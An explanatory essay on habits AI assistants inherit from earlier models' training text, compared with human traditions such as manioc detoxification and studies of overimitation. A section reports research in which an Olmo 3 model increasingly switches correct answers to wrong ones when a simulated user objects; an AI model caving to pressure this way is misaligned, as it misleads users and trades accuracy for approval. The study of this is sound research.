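# Inherited AI assistant behaviours that nobody can explain, and the risks of removing them

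## What an inherited behaviour is, and why removing one can be risky

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude learn from huge amounts of text, some of it written by earlier AI assistants. A new assistant can therefore pick up habits from its predecessors that no developer chose. Some of these habits are a nuisance and some have no effect, but others may be useful in ways nobody has noticed. A developer who removes a useful one finds out what it did only after it is gone.

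In an invented example, a company's assistant restates every request before it starts work. When a user types "move Thursday's meeting", it first writes that it will move the budget meeting on Thursday the 12th to Friday. Nobody at the company put the habit there. Most users skim past the extra sentence, and a developer who wants faster answers trains the habit away. Response times fall the same day. Some weeks later the support desk has more wrong bookings to fix, and it takes a while for anyone to connect them with the missing sentence, which had let users catch a misreading before the assistant acted on it.

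The restating habit is an inherited convention, meaning a regular way of behaving that a model acquired from earlier assistants' outputs and that nobody deliberately specified for it. When a developer trains a small model on a stronger model's solutions to teach it algebra, and the small model also picks up the stronger model's way of opening a solution, that opening is an inherited convention. The algebra is not, because the developer specified it.

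### How developers make an assistant

Developers train an assistant on data in several stages, rather than programming it like ordinary software. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* uses the word "grow" for this process. Text from older assistants can enter the training data at each stage.

A model is first trained to predict what comes next in documents such as news articles, code and forum threads. A model with only this training is usually called a base model (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026, *The Persona Selection Model*). It can already serve as a crude assistant. If a developer gives it the opening of a dialogue between a user and a helpful assistant, the most likely continuation is a helpful reply. Text from older assistants enters the training data at this stage because people paste chatbot answers into forums, articles and code, and web crawlers collect those pages.

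Next comes supervised fine-tuning, further training on example responses, which the model learns to reproduce. The team behind the Evon models explains in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) that prediction leaves a model fluent without making it a helpful assistant; fine-tuning teaches it to follow a request, hold a conversation and give a final answer. The quantity that this training reduces, as *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) sets it out, is

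$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)\right]$$

Here x is a question, y is the example response, y_t is one token of it (a word or part of a word), and π is the probability that the model, with its current settings θ, assigns to that token given everything before it. The sum weights every token equally, so if the example opens by restating the question, training pushes the model to reproduce the restatement just as it does the solution.

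In reinforcement learning, the model produces responses, a scoring system gives each one a score, called the reward signal, and training makes the high-scoring responses more likely. In one common version, the model answers the same question several times, and each answer's score minus the group's average determines how strongly training favours or discourages it. That number applies to every token in the answer, so a habit that appears more often in the good answers than in the bad ones becomes more common, whether or not it made them good.

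Developers usually keep secret how much of their training data comes from other models, but the Allen Institute for AI published all the training data for its Olmo 3 family of models. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report using other models' text at nearly every step of training the reasoning version. Late in the prediction stage, they added billions of words' worth of mathematical web pages rewritten by Alibaba's Qwen3, along with step-by-step reasoning from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini. Fine-tuning used about 2.27 million examples, with most of the answers produced by two Chinese reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. They then used pairs of answers to teach the model to favour those of a large Qwen3 model over those of a very small one. In reinforcement learning, another language model scored the open-ended chat answers, so Olmo 3 learned from that model's judgements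 rather than its text.

The Olmo team filtered the fine-tuning examples to remove answers that mentioned other developers, broke off midway or repeated themselves excessively. A restated request has none of these visible features, so it would presumably pass the filters.

Less public information is available about commercial models. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists synthetic data from language models, including some unreleased Anthropic models, chats from users who allow it, and web pages collected up to July 2026. AIAL's *Claude Opus 5*, an outside evaluation of Anthropic's disclosures, finds that they describe the data mostly in general terms. Outsiders can tell that the training data included text from older assistants, but not which behaviours the model inherited from it.

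### Function, cause and stated reason

Asking why an assistant restates requests can mean asking about the habit's function, the cause that keeps it going, or the reasons people state for it. In the invented case, its function is to let users catch misreadings. Its cause is that the fine-tuning examples came from an older assistant that opened its answers that way. The company describes the habit as a courtesy in its style guide, and the assistant produces a sentence about being thorough if a user asks. Both of these stated reasons could be wrong without affecting the bookings.

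Biologists have long distinguished what a behaviour is for from what causes it. Niko Tinbergen made this distinction for animals in 1963, and divided the causes into how the behaviour evolved, what mechanism produces it and how it develops in the individual. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) applies the scheme to AI, where development corresponds to the training data and methods, mechanism to the model's internal workings, and evolution to the incentives that shaped the dominant models. The scheme leaves out stated reasons, since animals give none. For people, the sociologist Robert Merton also distinguished the reason given for a behaviour from its function, using the example of a rain dance, which the dancers perform to bring rain and which also holds the group together.

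For this subject, it is more useful to define a behaviour's function as an effect it has on something people care about, which would disappear if the behaviour did. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) discusses another influential view, that a thing's function is what someone designed it to do. On that view, an inherited convention would have no function, because nobody designed it. But a thing's function can change after it is designed, as when Play-Doh, which began as a wallpaper cleaner, became a toy.

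A habit can also acquire a function later. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* points out that outside companies build software that depends on assistants' current behaviour. For example, most assistants refuse blatantly harmful requests, so this software often has no filter of its own. An assistant's habit of restating the request might start as padding, but another program might later use the restatement to keep its records.

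A habit sometimes survives because it is useful. Forethought describes companies that run a model on problems with checkable answers, keep the reasoning from the successful attempts and train later models on it. A habit that helped the model succeed would survive this process, but so would one that merely happened to be present in those attempts. A habit's survival is therefore only weak evidence that it is useful.

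### Three questions to ask of any behaviour

A behaviour can be inherited, it can be useful, and its use can be unexplained, meaning that the people concerned cannot say what it does or how. Any one of these being true implies nothing about the other two, and real cases show some of them occurring without the others.

In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) gave the smaller Olmo 3 chat model a thousand multiple-choice questions that it answered correctly, had a simulated user object, and counted how often it switched to a wrong answer. The rate rose from 12% after fine-tuning to 32% after training on pairs of answers, although the pairs contained no example of an assistant giving in. Two Qwen3 models supplied most of the effect. When the researchers swapped them, so that training favoured the smaller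 one's answers, the rate fell to 0.6%. How this unwanted habit passed from other models through the data is puzzling, but its effect is clear, since a user who objects to a correct answer is more likely to be given a wrong one.

Emotional language may not have been passed on by an earlier assistant. Marks and colleagues mention that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and that its reasoning was worse when it did. Their best guess is that such language comes from the human characters in the prediction data. It is less clear whether the panic harms the reasoning or only accompanies it.

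| Inherited | Useful | Use unexplained | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Restating requests, in the invented case above |
| Yes | Yes | No | Running the tests after editing code, a habit from an older assistant's transcripts whose point any programmer can see (invented) |
| Yes | No | Yes | A stock closing phrase that does nothing, though nobody has checked (invented) |
| Yes | No | No | Giving up correct answers under pressure, as Blank and colleagues measured |
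| No | Yes | Yes | Writing each sum twice, a trick that emerged in reinforcement learning and improves accuracy for no known reason (invented) |
| No | Yes | No | Refusing to help with a weapon, under a rule that the developer wrote and justified |
| No | No | Yes | Gemini's expressions of panic, if Marks and colleagues are right about their origin |

Restating requests and the empty closing phrase look the same to a developer deciding whether to remove them. Both came from older assistants, both take up time, and nobody can name a use for either. Deleting the closing phrase is harmless, but deleting the restatement does considerable harm that is easy to miss. The time saved shows up immediately in the metric the developer is watching, while the errors appear later, scattered across many users, in a metric that nobody had connected with the habit.

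Forethought makes a related point about the written rules that companies set for their models. A company has a fair idea where its existing rules go wrong because they have been used in billions of interactions, whereas a substantial change can cause problems that nobody has thought to look for. The same reasoning seems to apply to unwritten habits, but it is too broad, since it would justify keeping a habit of caving to pressure as much as a habit of restating requests. Leaving a habit alone also has a downside, because the assistant's answers may become training data for the next assistant and pass the habit on. Forethought calls this "direct inertia", and suspects that it is easy to overcome for narrow habits that people notice and much harder for diffuse attitudes. If so, a developer can usually take time to study something like the restating habit before deciding whether to remove it.

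### Who lacks the explanation

A practice is causally opaque when its users cannot tell which of its steps produce the result, or how. A well-known example from human tradition is the long processing that makes poisonous manioc roots safe to eat. With an assistant, it is less obvious whose ignorance counts. *Opacity thought through* (Beisbart, 2021) examines the work of the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who defined a process as opaque to a particular person at a particular time if that person does not then know all of its relevant elements. It is *essentially* opaque if the person's nature rules out ever knowing them all.

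Developers hold the training data and can run experiments, but they may never have thought to investigate the habit. Users see only the output, but they may know the habit's function better than the developers do if they are the ones who keep catching misreadings. Or they may depend on it without noticing. The model can produce an explanation on request, but the explanation comes from the same training as the habit and may not describe what the habit does.

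Comparing bookings made with and without the sentence could settle whether restating requests prevents wrong bookings, even if the arithmetic inside the model stayed as obscure as before. Crooked Timber's *On Humphreys opacity, reverse engineering, and social externalities of LLMs* (2026) observes that neither users nor engineers can currently follow, in real time, the steps that lead to a model's output. Beisbart objects that Humphreys's definition of opacity leaves unclear which elements are relevant, and it is doubtful that every addition inside a computer is. Here the relevant elements are the sentence, the user's reaction and the booking, so being unable to follow the model's steps matters less than it may seem.

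So "unexplained" often means only that nobody has looked. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) recounts that nobody could explain the growing number of goblin metaphors in its models' answers until staff searched for the source and found a reward signal that favoured them. Other searches find only part of the explanation. Blank and colleagues identified the pair of models behind the caving, but when they used a tracing method to pick out suspect training examples and removed up to 60,000 of them, the habit barely weakened. They concluded that the signal is spread thinly across the whole dataset, in which case there may be no short list of responsible examples to find. In the invented company, "no known purpose" meant that nobody had compared the bookings with and without the sentence.

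## Useful human practices whose users cannot say why they work

Researchers have studied a few traditions closely enough to show what they do, even though the people who follow them cannot say why they work. The most famous example is the processing of manioc, a starchy root also known as cassava, though it is less mysterious than commonly believed.

### Manioc in the Colombian Amazon

Manioc contains compounds that release cyanide when an animal crushes or chews the root. Sweet varieties contain so little that people can just boil or roast them. Bitter varieties need much more work, yet the Tukanoans, an indigenous people of the Colombian Amazon, choose to grow mostly bitter manioc. Wilson and Dufour (2002), in *Why "Bitter" Cassava?*, tested whether bitter varieties give bigger harvests. The poison keeps off insects and other pests.

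Joseph Henrich, a professor of human evolutionary biology, describes the Tukanoan procedure in a chapter that the University of Notre Dame's *How should people approach traditions?* reprints at length. Women scrape and grate the roots, then wash the pulp to separate the liquid, starch and fibre. They boil the liquid into a drink. The starch and fibre sit for two more days before they are baked and eaten. All this takes about a quarter of a woman's day.

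Although it isn't obvious, grating the root starts the reaction that releases its cyanide. Most of the cyanide is bound in a compound called linamarin, and each cell keeps linamarin apart from the enzyme that breaks it down. *Processing techniques to reduce toxicity and antinutrients of cassava* explains that crushing ruptures the cells and brings the two together. The released cyanide dissolves in water and evaporates easily, so washing removes some of it and heating removes more. Cooking a bitter root whole works badly because heat destroys the enzyme but leaves the linamarin intact, and gut bacteria can then release the cyanide.

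The anthropologist Darna Dufour and her colleagues measured the cyanide in Tukanoan manioc through the stages of processing. It fell at each stage and ended at a negligible level. Amazonian methods typically remove 97 to 99% of the cyanide.

Henrich notes that someone learning this procedure has rarely, if ever, seen cyanide poisoning, because the procedure works. He asks the reader to imagine a Tukanoan mother who decides that the purpose of the labour is to remove the bitter taste. She finds by experiment that a much shorter process does this, and she spends the time she saves on her children. Nothing goes wrong for years, but then her family develops symptoms of chronic cyanide poisoning, such as goitre or paralysed legs, and by then nobody would think of blaming the manioc. Henrich concludes that the procedure survives because people take it on faith, and that natural selection favoured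 people who trusted inherited practices over their own judgement.

The mother is hypothetical, and Henrich gives no record of a Tukanoan family that did what she does. He says that boiling bitter manioc prevents the immediate symptoms, but boiling leaves the linamarin in place, so a cook who relied on it might discover that it was unsafe sooner than Henrich supposes.

### Keeping a practice for one reason and benefiting for another

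Mercier and Morin, in *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?*, reply that Henrich treats an easy question and a harder one as a single puzzle. The early, laborious steps remove most of the cyanide, and anyone can see their point because they remove the bitterness and prevent violent illness. The harm from bad processing can appear very quickly. In Uganda in 2017, badly prepared manioc flour made 98 people ill within a few hours and killed two of them, according to MDLinx's *This root vegetable is both a nutritious superfood and a potentially lethal poison*.

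That leaves the final wait, which removes the last of the cyanide and whose health benefit nobody could easily notice. Mercier and Morin emailed Dufour to ask whether it made any difference to the taste. She replied that the delay improves fermentation, which gives the bread a more sourdough-like taste and a texture that people prefer, and that Tukanoans often commented on how well a woman made her bread. She also described the last steps as "costly in time, but not effort". So the exhausting part of the work has an obvious benefit, while the part with the hidden benefit mostly consists of leaving the food alone. (Mercier and Morin write as though the manioc were boiled before it rests, whereas in Henrich's description only the liquid is. Their argument depends on the wait, so the slip does little damage.)

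Mercier and Morin admit that this does not refute Henrich. The Tukanoans might like sour bread because they grew up eating it, in which case they conformed first and acquired the taste later. Mercier and Morin propose giving people from several cultures bread made with and without the wait, to see whether outsiders also prefer the sour bread.

The reason a practice persists can differ from the reason it protects people. A woman who leaves the starch for two days to get better bread has a good reason for waiting, but it has nothing to do with cyanide. If an anthropologist asks why she waits, her truthful answer may leave the anthropologist believing that the wait is a matter of taste. The practice is also more fragile than it looks. If a trader sold her something that made fresh dough taste sour at once, she would lose both her reason to wait and the protection that waiting gave her.

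The rest of the procedure may have a similar history. Manioc roots spoil soon after harvest, while flour and bread keep. One hypothesis is that people first grated and drained sweet manioc to store it, which also happened to remove cyanide. They could then safely eat more toxic manioc plants, so the bitter varieties could spread because they survived pests better. Under this hypothesis, nobody had to invent a way of removing poison. It is uncertain whether the sweet varieties came first.

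Henrich's chapter also describes a practice that may depend on its users having the wrong explanation for it. Naskapi hunters in Labrador used to heat the shoulder blade of a caribou over coals and read the cracks as a map of where to hunt. If hunters return to places where they had luck before, the caribou can learn to avoid those places, so choosing at random may work better. Henrich suggests that the cracks served as a crude randomiser, and that hunters who understood this would probably have gone back to following their hunches. The hunters' explanation of this inherited practice was presumably wrong, but its usefulness is a conjecture with little evidence behind it. Henrich says only that the cracks were probably random, and he offers no comparison of hunts with and without the ritual.

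### Where people cut the processing short

Manioc reached Africa about 400 years ago, probably without much of the Amazonian knowledge of how to process it. African farmers developed their own methods, some quite different from the Amazonian ones, and many of these remove about as much cyanide. But people in parts of Africa still get konzo, a permanent paralysis of the legs that mainly affects children and women of childbearing age. It occurs where people eat a lot of poorly processed bitter manioc and little protein.

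In 1981 a large epidemic broke out in northern Mozambique during a drought, and the country's health ministry counted 1,102 cases. The people involved knew the rule for processing manioc, so this was not Henrich's imaginary mother on a larger scale. Hans Rosling, the district doctor, recalled in *Factfulness*, in a passage a reader quoted in reply to Mercier and Morin, that everyone there had always known manioc needed three days of processing. He wrote that the harvest failed across the country that year, while the government was paying record prices for processed manioc. Poor farmers sold everything they had, came home hungry and ate roots straight from the field. The ministry's investigators also found that families had shortened the sun-drying.

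The drought also raised the amount of cyanide in the manioc, which cooks could not see, because the plants produce more of it when they are short of water. Roots that had been fairly safe in earlier years now needed more processing, just when people had less time for it. In later tests, flour from markets in northern Mozambique contained about 40 parts per million of cyanide in an ordinary year and 100 to 200 in a drought year. The World Health Organization recommends no more than 10.

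Rosling also remarked that, because everyone followed the rule, nobody had heard of anyone being poisoned. This part of his account fits Henrich's argument quite well, since people can follow a rule for generations without seeing what it prevents. But people broke the rule in 1981 because they were hungry, not because they had reasoned that some steps were unnecessary.

The situation in Nigeria is nearly the reverse. In one survey, over 90% of farmers and 70% of food processors did not think of manioc as toxic. Yet they make gari, a manioc meal, by a process that removes cyanide more effectively than most others, and konzo is rare in West Africa. Not knowing about the toxicity does little visible harm as long as the method stays the same, but it may do some, since another study estimated that 9% of Nigerians had low-level cyanide poisoning.

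A closer match to the mother in Henrich's example comes from Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of Congo. After a new road to the capital made manioc the main cash crop in one area, people there shortened the processing to save time, and konzo followed. Their reason was sensible, but the disease appeared later and was hard to connect with the shorter processing.

Processing may not fully explain the Amazonians' good health. The body needs sulphur from protein to neutralise cyanide, and people along the Amazonian rivers eat a lot of fish, which supplies it. The Mozambican epidemic did relatively little harm on the coast, where people also ate fish. Since manioc foods on both continents contain some leftover cyanide, diet could explain much of the difference in health. The two-day wait certainly lowers the cyanide in Tukanoan bread, but it is less clear than Henrich's story implies how much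 illness this prevents among people who regularly eat fish.

Maize is a better example of harm from ignorance. The peoples of Mexico and Central America cook it in water with lime or wood ash. The alkali loosens the hulls and makes a dough that holds together, so cooks have reason to use it even if they don't know that it also frees niacin, a vitamin the body otherwise gets very little of from maize. Europeans took the grain home without the treatment, and pellagra, a disease of the skin, gut and mind that can kill, appeared among poor people who ate little else. It later spread through the American South, where by the usual estimate it made about three million people ill and killed around 100,000 in the first four decades of the twentieth century. Many doctors thought it was an infection, and scientists identified niacin as the missing nutrient only in 1937. Poverty still determined who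 fell ill, because people who could afford meat or milk got enough niacin without treating their maize.

People who understand how a practice works can sometimes shorten it safely. The chemist Howard Bradbury developed a way to treat manioc flour that still contains cyanide. People mix the flour with water into a thick paste, spread it thinly over a basket and leave it in the shade for five hours, and most of the cyanide escapes. A cook who only wanted to remove a bitter taste would have no reason to think of this.

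### How far improvement depends on understanding

Old traditions leave few records of how they developed, so it is hard to tell whether people reasoned their way to manioc processing or stumbled on it. Maxime Derex and three colleagues tried to watch a technology improve in the laboratory. They built a wheel with a movable weight on each of its four spokes, which rolled down a sloping track one metre long. French university students, working in 14 chains of five, each had five attempts to make the wheel roll faster by moving the weights. Each student after the first in a chain saw the previous student's last two arrangements and how fast the wheel had rolled with each.

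The wheel's speed depends on how close the weights are to the hub and whether the wheel's centre of mass is off-centre in a direction that helps it start. After their attempts, the students predicted which wheel in each of ten pairs would be faster, or answered "no difference".

On their last attempt, the first students in the chains built wheels that averaged 123.6 metres an hour, taking about 29 seconds to cover the track. The fifth students' wheels averaged 145.7, or about 25 seconds. The fastest possible wheel would have reached roughly 154. The fifth students did not understand the wheel any better than the first. The first students got an average of 4.6 of the ten predictions right, and the fifth got 4.5.

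In another 14 chains, the students could also write down a theory for the next person. The wheels improved at about the same rate. Most of the theories were wrong or covered only one of the two factors, and students who inherited a theory about one factor understood that factor better and the other worse. Because of the partial theory, they also tried a narrower range of wheels and missed arrangements that would have shown them the other factor.

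Some researchers dispute that understanding matters so little. Osiurak and Reynaud argue in *The elephant in the room* that research on how technology accumulates has concentrated on social abilities such as teaching and imitation and neglected people's ability to reason about physical objects. In *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, François Osiurak recounts how his team came to doubt Derex's test. One of its three answer options, "no difference", was never correct. Students who expected each option to be correct equally often might have chosen it about a third of the time and lost those points whatever they knew. The team rebuilt the wheel, wrote two 24-question tests without that option, and added a comparison group who had never used the wheel. This time, understanding rose along with the wheel's speed.

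The objection to the test is fair, but a flaw that lowers everyone's score would hide a rise in understanding from one student to the next only if it also made the test too crude to detect the rise. The new result also doesn't show whether students who understand the wheel build faster ones, or whether students who inherit fast wheels learn from looking at them.

In *The roles of cultural transmission and causal reasoning in the cultural evolution of technology*, Saral, Ibáñez de Aldecoa and Derex varied whether there was anything for participants to understand. They ran two online experiments, each with 450 people in chains of five. Some participants adjusted a simulated wheel and watched it roll. Others moved four sliders and were paid exactly what the wheel would have earned them, but were not told about any wheel. For a third group, the researchers shuffled the payments at random among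 the 20,736 possible settings, so knowing what one setting paid did not help predict what another would pay. This group could improve only by finding a good setting by chance and passing it on.

Even the third group improved. In the first experiment, their average payment per try, out of a maximum of 40 pence, rose by about 1.3 pence with each person in the chain. People with a real pattern to exploit earned about 11 pence more throughout, but much of that advantage was there from the start, because beginners like to place all the sliders at equal distances and such settings happen to pay well on this wheel. The second experiment removed this advantage by making one weight twice as heavy as the others and changing the goal to making the wheel go slowly.

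In the second experiment, a real pattern was worth about 3.9 pence a try. Participants with random payments gained just under 1 pence per person in the chain, so they needed four handovers to gain what the pattern was worth from the start. This substantially supports Osiurak's view. But the advantage came mostly in the first three generations, after which progress levelled off, and later participants often began by worsening the settings they had inherited. Rough ideas about what works help people find promising settings, but are less useful for improving a design that is already good. Knowing that the sliders represented a wheel made no measurable difference to earnings, which counts somewhat against the view that reasoning about physical objects in particular drives improvement.

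All these experiments are very different from village life. *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* notes that participants in the wheel studies it examines had learned some physics at school, and that sitting at a screen has little in common with making a bow, tracking an animal and carrying the meat home. Evidence from people who depend on a technology is therefore especially useful.

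Among the Hadza of northern Tanzania, over 95% of men own a bow, and bows bring in most of the group's meat. Arizona State University's *Researchers take aim at the evolution of traditional technologies* (2021) describes how Jacob Harris, Brian Wood and Robert Boyd investigated what the bow makers know. Harris and Wood interviewed 64 skilled makers aged 15 to 77 in five camps. They asked, for example, whether a bow that is harder to pull shoots arrows faster, and whether the distance between the string and the inside of the bow matters. They then compared the answers with engineering research.

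The bow makers understood some of the trade-offs and not others. Older men knew no more than younger ones, and no one stood out as an expert. Some design choices seemed to follow custom instead of performance. Harris concludes that complete understanding is unnecessary, but that some features of the bow probably do depend on understanding. Interviews test only what people can put into words, and a man who gives the wrong answer about the string may still notice when a bow feels wrong in his hands and correct it. Much like manioc, the bow is inherited and useful but only partly unexplained.

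### When an unexplained practice is likely to be useful

These cases suggest that an unexplained practice is more likely to be useful when people have tried different versions of it, the versions have gone through many rounds of selection, the outcome that drove the selection is the one that matters, and the environment has stayed much the same. How far AI training meets these conditions is an open question.

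Selection can improve a practice only if people try different versions of it. The participants with random payments improved only because they kept trying new settings, and the students who inherited half a theory show how easily people stop looking. Group size also matters. A single mistake can lose a good design in a chain with one person at each step, but in a village somebody else is probably still using it. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study of cultural evolution* reports that technologies are more likely to improve in larger groups, and in groups whose members are only partly connected.

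Five students were enough to make a wheel with four weights nearly as fast as possible. Processing manioc involves many more choices, and Amazonians have had over 8,000 years to make them. African farmers reached comparable results in about 400 years, so the number of households experimenting may matter as much as the number of years. A practice's age alone is poor evidence that it is useful, because people also faithfully copy steps that do nothing, which psychologists call overimitation.

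The manioc example is weakest on the question of which outcome drives selection. The students could see their wheel's speed immediately, and they were paid for it. A Tukanoan cook finds out within days how her bread tastes, but chronic cyanide poisoning takes years to appear and resembles other illnesses. If cooks keep the two-day wait because of taste, it protects people only to the extent that better-tasting bread also contains less cyanide. It probably does, since fermentation produces the sour taste, and in experiments on roots from Burundi, the length of fermentation was one of the main influences on how much cyanide disappeared. That link is a lucky coincidence, and a different recipe might taste good without removing as much cyanide.

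Henrich thinks people tend to copy healthier and more successful families, so health affects which practices spread even if nobody knows what made those families healthy. This could work, but slowly, and it would also spread whatever else those families did. It would favour little besides survival. As the University of Notre Dame commentary on his chapter notes, a tradition that helps people survive and reproduce need not be more moral, truthful, pleasant or efficient than the alternatives.

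Even a well-tested practice can fail when circumstances change. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* argues that someone who copies a technique without knowing why it works can keep succeeding only while the situation stays the same, because they do not know what to adjust when the materials or the task change. Mozambican families faced this in the drought, when the roots became more poisonous and the usual three days might no longer have been enough even for people who kept to them. Something similar could happen in the Amazon, where gold mining and land clearance have raised mercury levels in the rivers. People who respond by eating less fish will get less of the protein that helps them cope with leftover cyanide, so a woman who prepares her manioc exactly as her grandmother did could still be less well protected.

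## Why people copy steps that do nothing, and how empty practices survive

A girl who learns to process manioc from her mother cannot see which steps remove the cyanide, so it is safest for her to copy them all. But people sometimes copy a step even when they can see that it does nothing, which is called overimitation. Useless practices can therefore spread alongside useful ones, and some last a long time.

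### Copying useless steps from a puzzle box

At a sanctuary on an island in Lake Victoria, a researcher showed 12 young chimpanzees how to get food out of a box with a metal rod. The researcher first removed a bolt from the top of the box and pushed the rod into the hole underneath, where it hit a barrier. The researcher then opened a door at the front and used the rod to pull the food out of a tube. Only the steps at the front were needed to get the food. The experiment, reported in *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children (Homo sapiens)* (Horner and Whiten, 2005), used two versions of the box, one opaque and one clear. With the clear box, the chimpanzees could see that the rod stopped at the barrier.

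Six chimpanzees began with the opaque box, and the median animal put the rod into the useless top hole in 59% of its attempts. When they switched to the clear box, the median fell to 6%. The other six began with the clear box, mostly ignored the top hole, and continued to ignore it when they moved to the opaque box.

Sixteen children aged three and four, at two Scottish nurseries, tried the same boxes with a sticker as the prize. Seeing inside made no difference to them, and the median child put the rod into the top hole in 71% to 80% of attempts in every combination of box and order. Children in a pilot had told the experimenter they thought the game was about copying her. In the main experiment, she therefore told the children to do whatever they thought necessary and left the room, but they still copied her. The comparison between species is a little unfair because the demonstrator was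 human, so only the children were watching a member of their own species.

In *The hidden structure of overimitation*, Lyons, Young and Keil (2007) tried to stop children from copying useless steps. They first trained 63 children aged three to five to spot such steps. The experimenter would tap a jar with a feather, unscrew the lid and take out a toy dinosaur, then praise any child who said that the feather was unnecessary. Immediately afterwards, he opened an unfamiliar, largely transparent object using one useless step, and left the child alone with it. Compared with children who had not watched him, the trained children's odds of performing the useless step were about 147 times as high for one object, 22 times for another and 5 times for a third. Children who had done well in the training copied as much as those who had done badly.

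The experimenter then told each child that the experiment was over and, apparently in a rush, asked the child to check whether the toys were back inside for the next participant. Copying dropped for one of the three objects, but stayed well above the level of children who had never seen a demonstration. It did not drop significantly for the other two. In another version, the experimenter warned 29 children that he might do something silly and told them not to copy it. They copied about as often as children who had no warning.

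Copying did fall when the researchers separated the useless step from the toy. They built an object in two halves, with the step on one half and the toy in the other. Many children copied the step when a connector joined the halves, but when the halves stood apart, children performed it about as rarely as those who had not watched a demonstration.

When an adult takes a child aside and shows them a strange box, the child might reasonably conclude that copying is the point. Whiten, Allan and colleagues (2016), in *Social Learning in the Real-World*, avoided this problem by putting a transparent puzzle box among the games in a visitor area at Edinburgh Zoo. None of the visitors realised they were in an experiment. A researcher posing as a visitor opened the box once, useless steps included, laughed at the note inside, put it back and walked off. Of the 100 people who watched her and then got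 the note out themselves, 84 copied at least some of the useless steps. Only 18 of 121 people who had not watched her performed any of them. The visitors were between 4 and 62 years old, and the adults copied as much as the children.

Some visitors joined the comparison group because they reached the box before the demonstration could begin, so assignment was not entirely random. That is unlikely to explain such a large gap. It matters more that the useless steps took only a few seconds and that people playing games at a zoo are not in a hurry.

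Adults can also drop useless steps quickly. McGuigan, Gladstone and Cook (2012), in *Is the Cultural Transmission of Irrelevant Tool Actions in Adult Humans*, showed 31 students four demonstrations, three with five useless steps and one with none. The students copied an average of 3.2 useless steps if three different people had performed them, and 2.4 if one person had performed them three times. The experimenters then asked the students to check whether a second box was ready for the next participant, much as Lyons and colleagues had asked the children. This time the averages were 0.5 and 0.1. Unlike the zoo visitors, these students had seen the method work without the useless steps.

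### Why people copy the useless steps

Lyons and colleagues think that children copy a useless step because they come to believe it matters. On this view, a child who watches an adult deliberately handle an unfamiliar object automatically takes each action to be part of how the object works. This would explain why praise, hurry and warnings had so little effect. It would also explain why separating the halves reduced the copying, since even babies expect that one object cannot move another without touching it. The children also did not copy every detail. When the adult turned part of an object by an awkward handle, 78% of the children who copied the turn used an easier grip. They kept the step but changed how they did it, as people do with a step they consider necessary.

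Whiten and colleagues favour a milder version, in which people need only suppose that a step does something. They copy everything at first and drop the useless parts as they gain experience. This version fits the zoo results better, because 16 of the 100 visitors left out every useless step, which they should not have done if the belief were automatic.

When an object is simple, people probably don't copy useless steps because they mistakenly believe the steps help. In *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children*, Marsh, Ropar and Hamilton (2014) used tasks such as taking a toy out of a plain box, where the demonstrator tapped the lid twice before lifting it. Although 94 children aged five to eight were asked to get each toy out as quickly as they could, 62% of them copied at least one useless step in five tasks, and older children copied more than younger ones. The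 children later rated the actions from sensible to silly. Compared with the useful steps, they rated the useless steps they had copied as sillier than the ones they had left out. That difference was only borderline statistically significant, but children who thought that tapping helped to open the box should have rated it as sensible.

Another explanation is that children take the useless step to be a social rule about the proper way to do something. Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2018) point out that a child who thinks this should expect everyone to follow the rule and regard skipping the step as a mistake. In several experiments, preschool children did protest when a puppet skipped the useless steps, even if it still got the reward. Whiten and colleagues object that the adults in these experiments had strongly hinted that there was a right way. In one warm-up game, for instance, they had encouraged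 the children to correct the puppet's errors, whereas nobody at the zoo gave such hints.

If people copy useless steps because the steps look like social rules, they should copy more often after watching two people perform them together. *Effects of Joint Action Observation on Children's Imitation* (Rizvanović, Király and Sebanz, 2025) tested this with 101 children in Vienna and Budapest, who copied about equally often whether they had watched one adult or two. This is mild evidence against the social-rule explanation, though one adult may be enough to suggest a rule to a young child.

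Marsh and colleagues also describe an earlier study that asked five-year-olds why they were about to perform a useless step. Only 10% said that it helped to produce the result. The other 90% could not give a reason and did not mention a rule. Children may follow a rule they cannot put into words, so their silence is stronger evidence against a conscious belief than against either explanation.

Some researchers think that children copy in order to be like the demonstrator, or to be liked. In the experiment by Marsh and colleagues, children copied an average of 2.9 out of five useless steps from a person in the room but only 1.2 from a person on video. In a study by Mark Nielsen and Cornelia Blank, four- and five-year-olds saw one adult use a long method and another use a short one, and were more likely to choose the long method if the adult who had used it stayed in the room. When McGuigan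 and colleagues repeated this with adults, it made no difference who stayed. The zoo visitors also copied a stranger who had already left.

If affiliation is the main motive, children should copy less from someone they have reason to dislike. In *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* (Schleihauf and Hoehl, 2021), five-year-olds watched one adult tear up a colleague's drawing and another comfort the victim. One of the two adults then took a marble from a clear box, adding four useless steps. Children copied an average of 2.1 useless steps from the kind adult and 1.6 from the nasty one, a difference that was not statistically significant. Children who had seen no demonstration performed an average of 0.6 steps, usually by pushing a lever that looked as if it should be pushed. When the other adult then showed how to get the marble without the useless steps, the averages fell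 from 2.1 to 1.2 and from 1.6 to 1.0.

Schleihauf and Hoehl conclude that children first copy without much thought, and consider whom they like only once they know there is another way. The results support the first claim better than the second. After seeing the short method, only the children who had first learned from the kind adult still performed significantly more useless steps than the untrained children. But the second claim depends on a difference between the two trained groups, and that difference was not significant.

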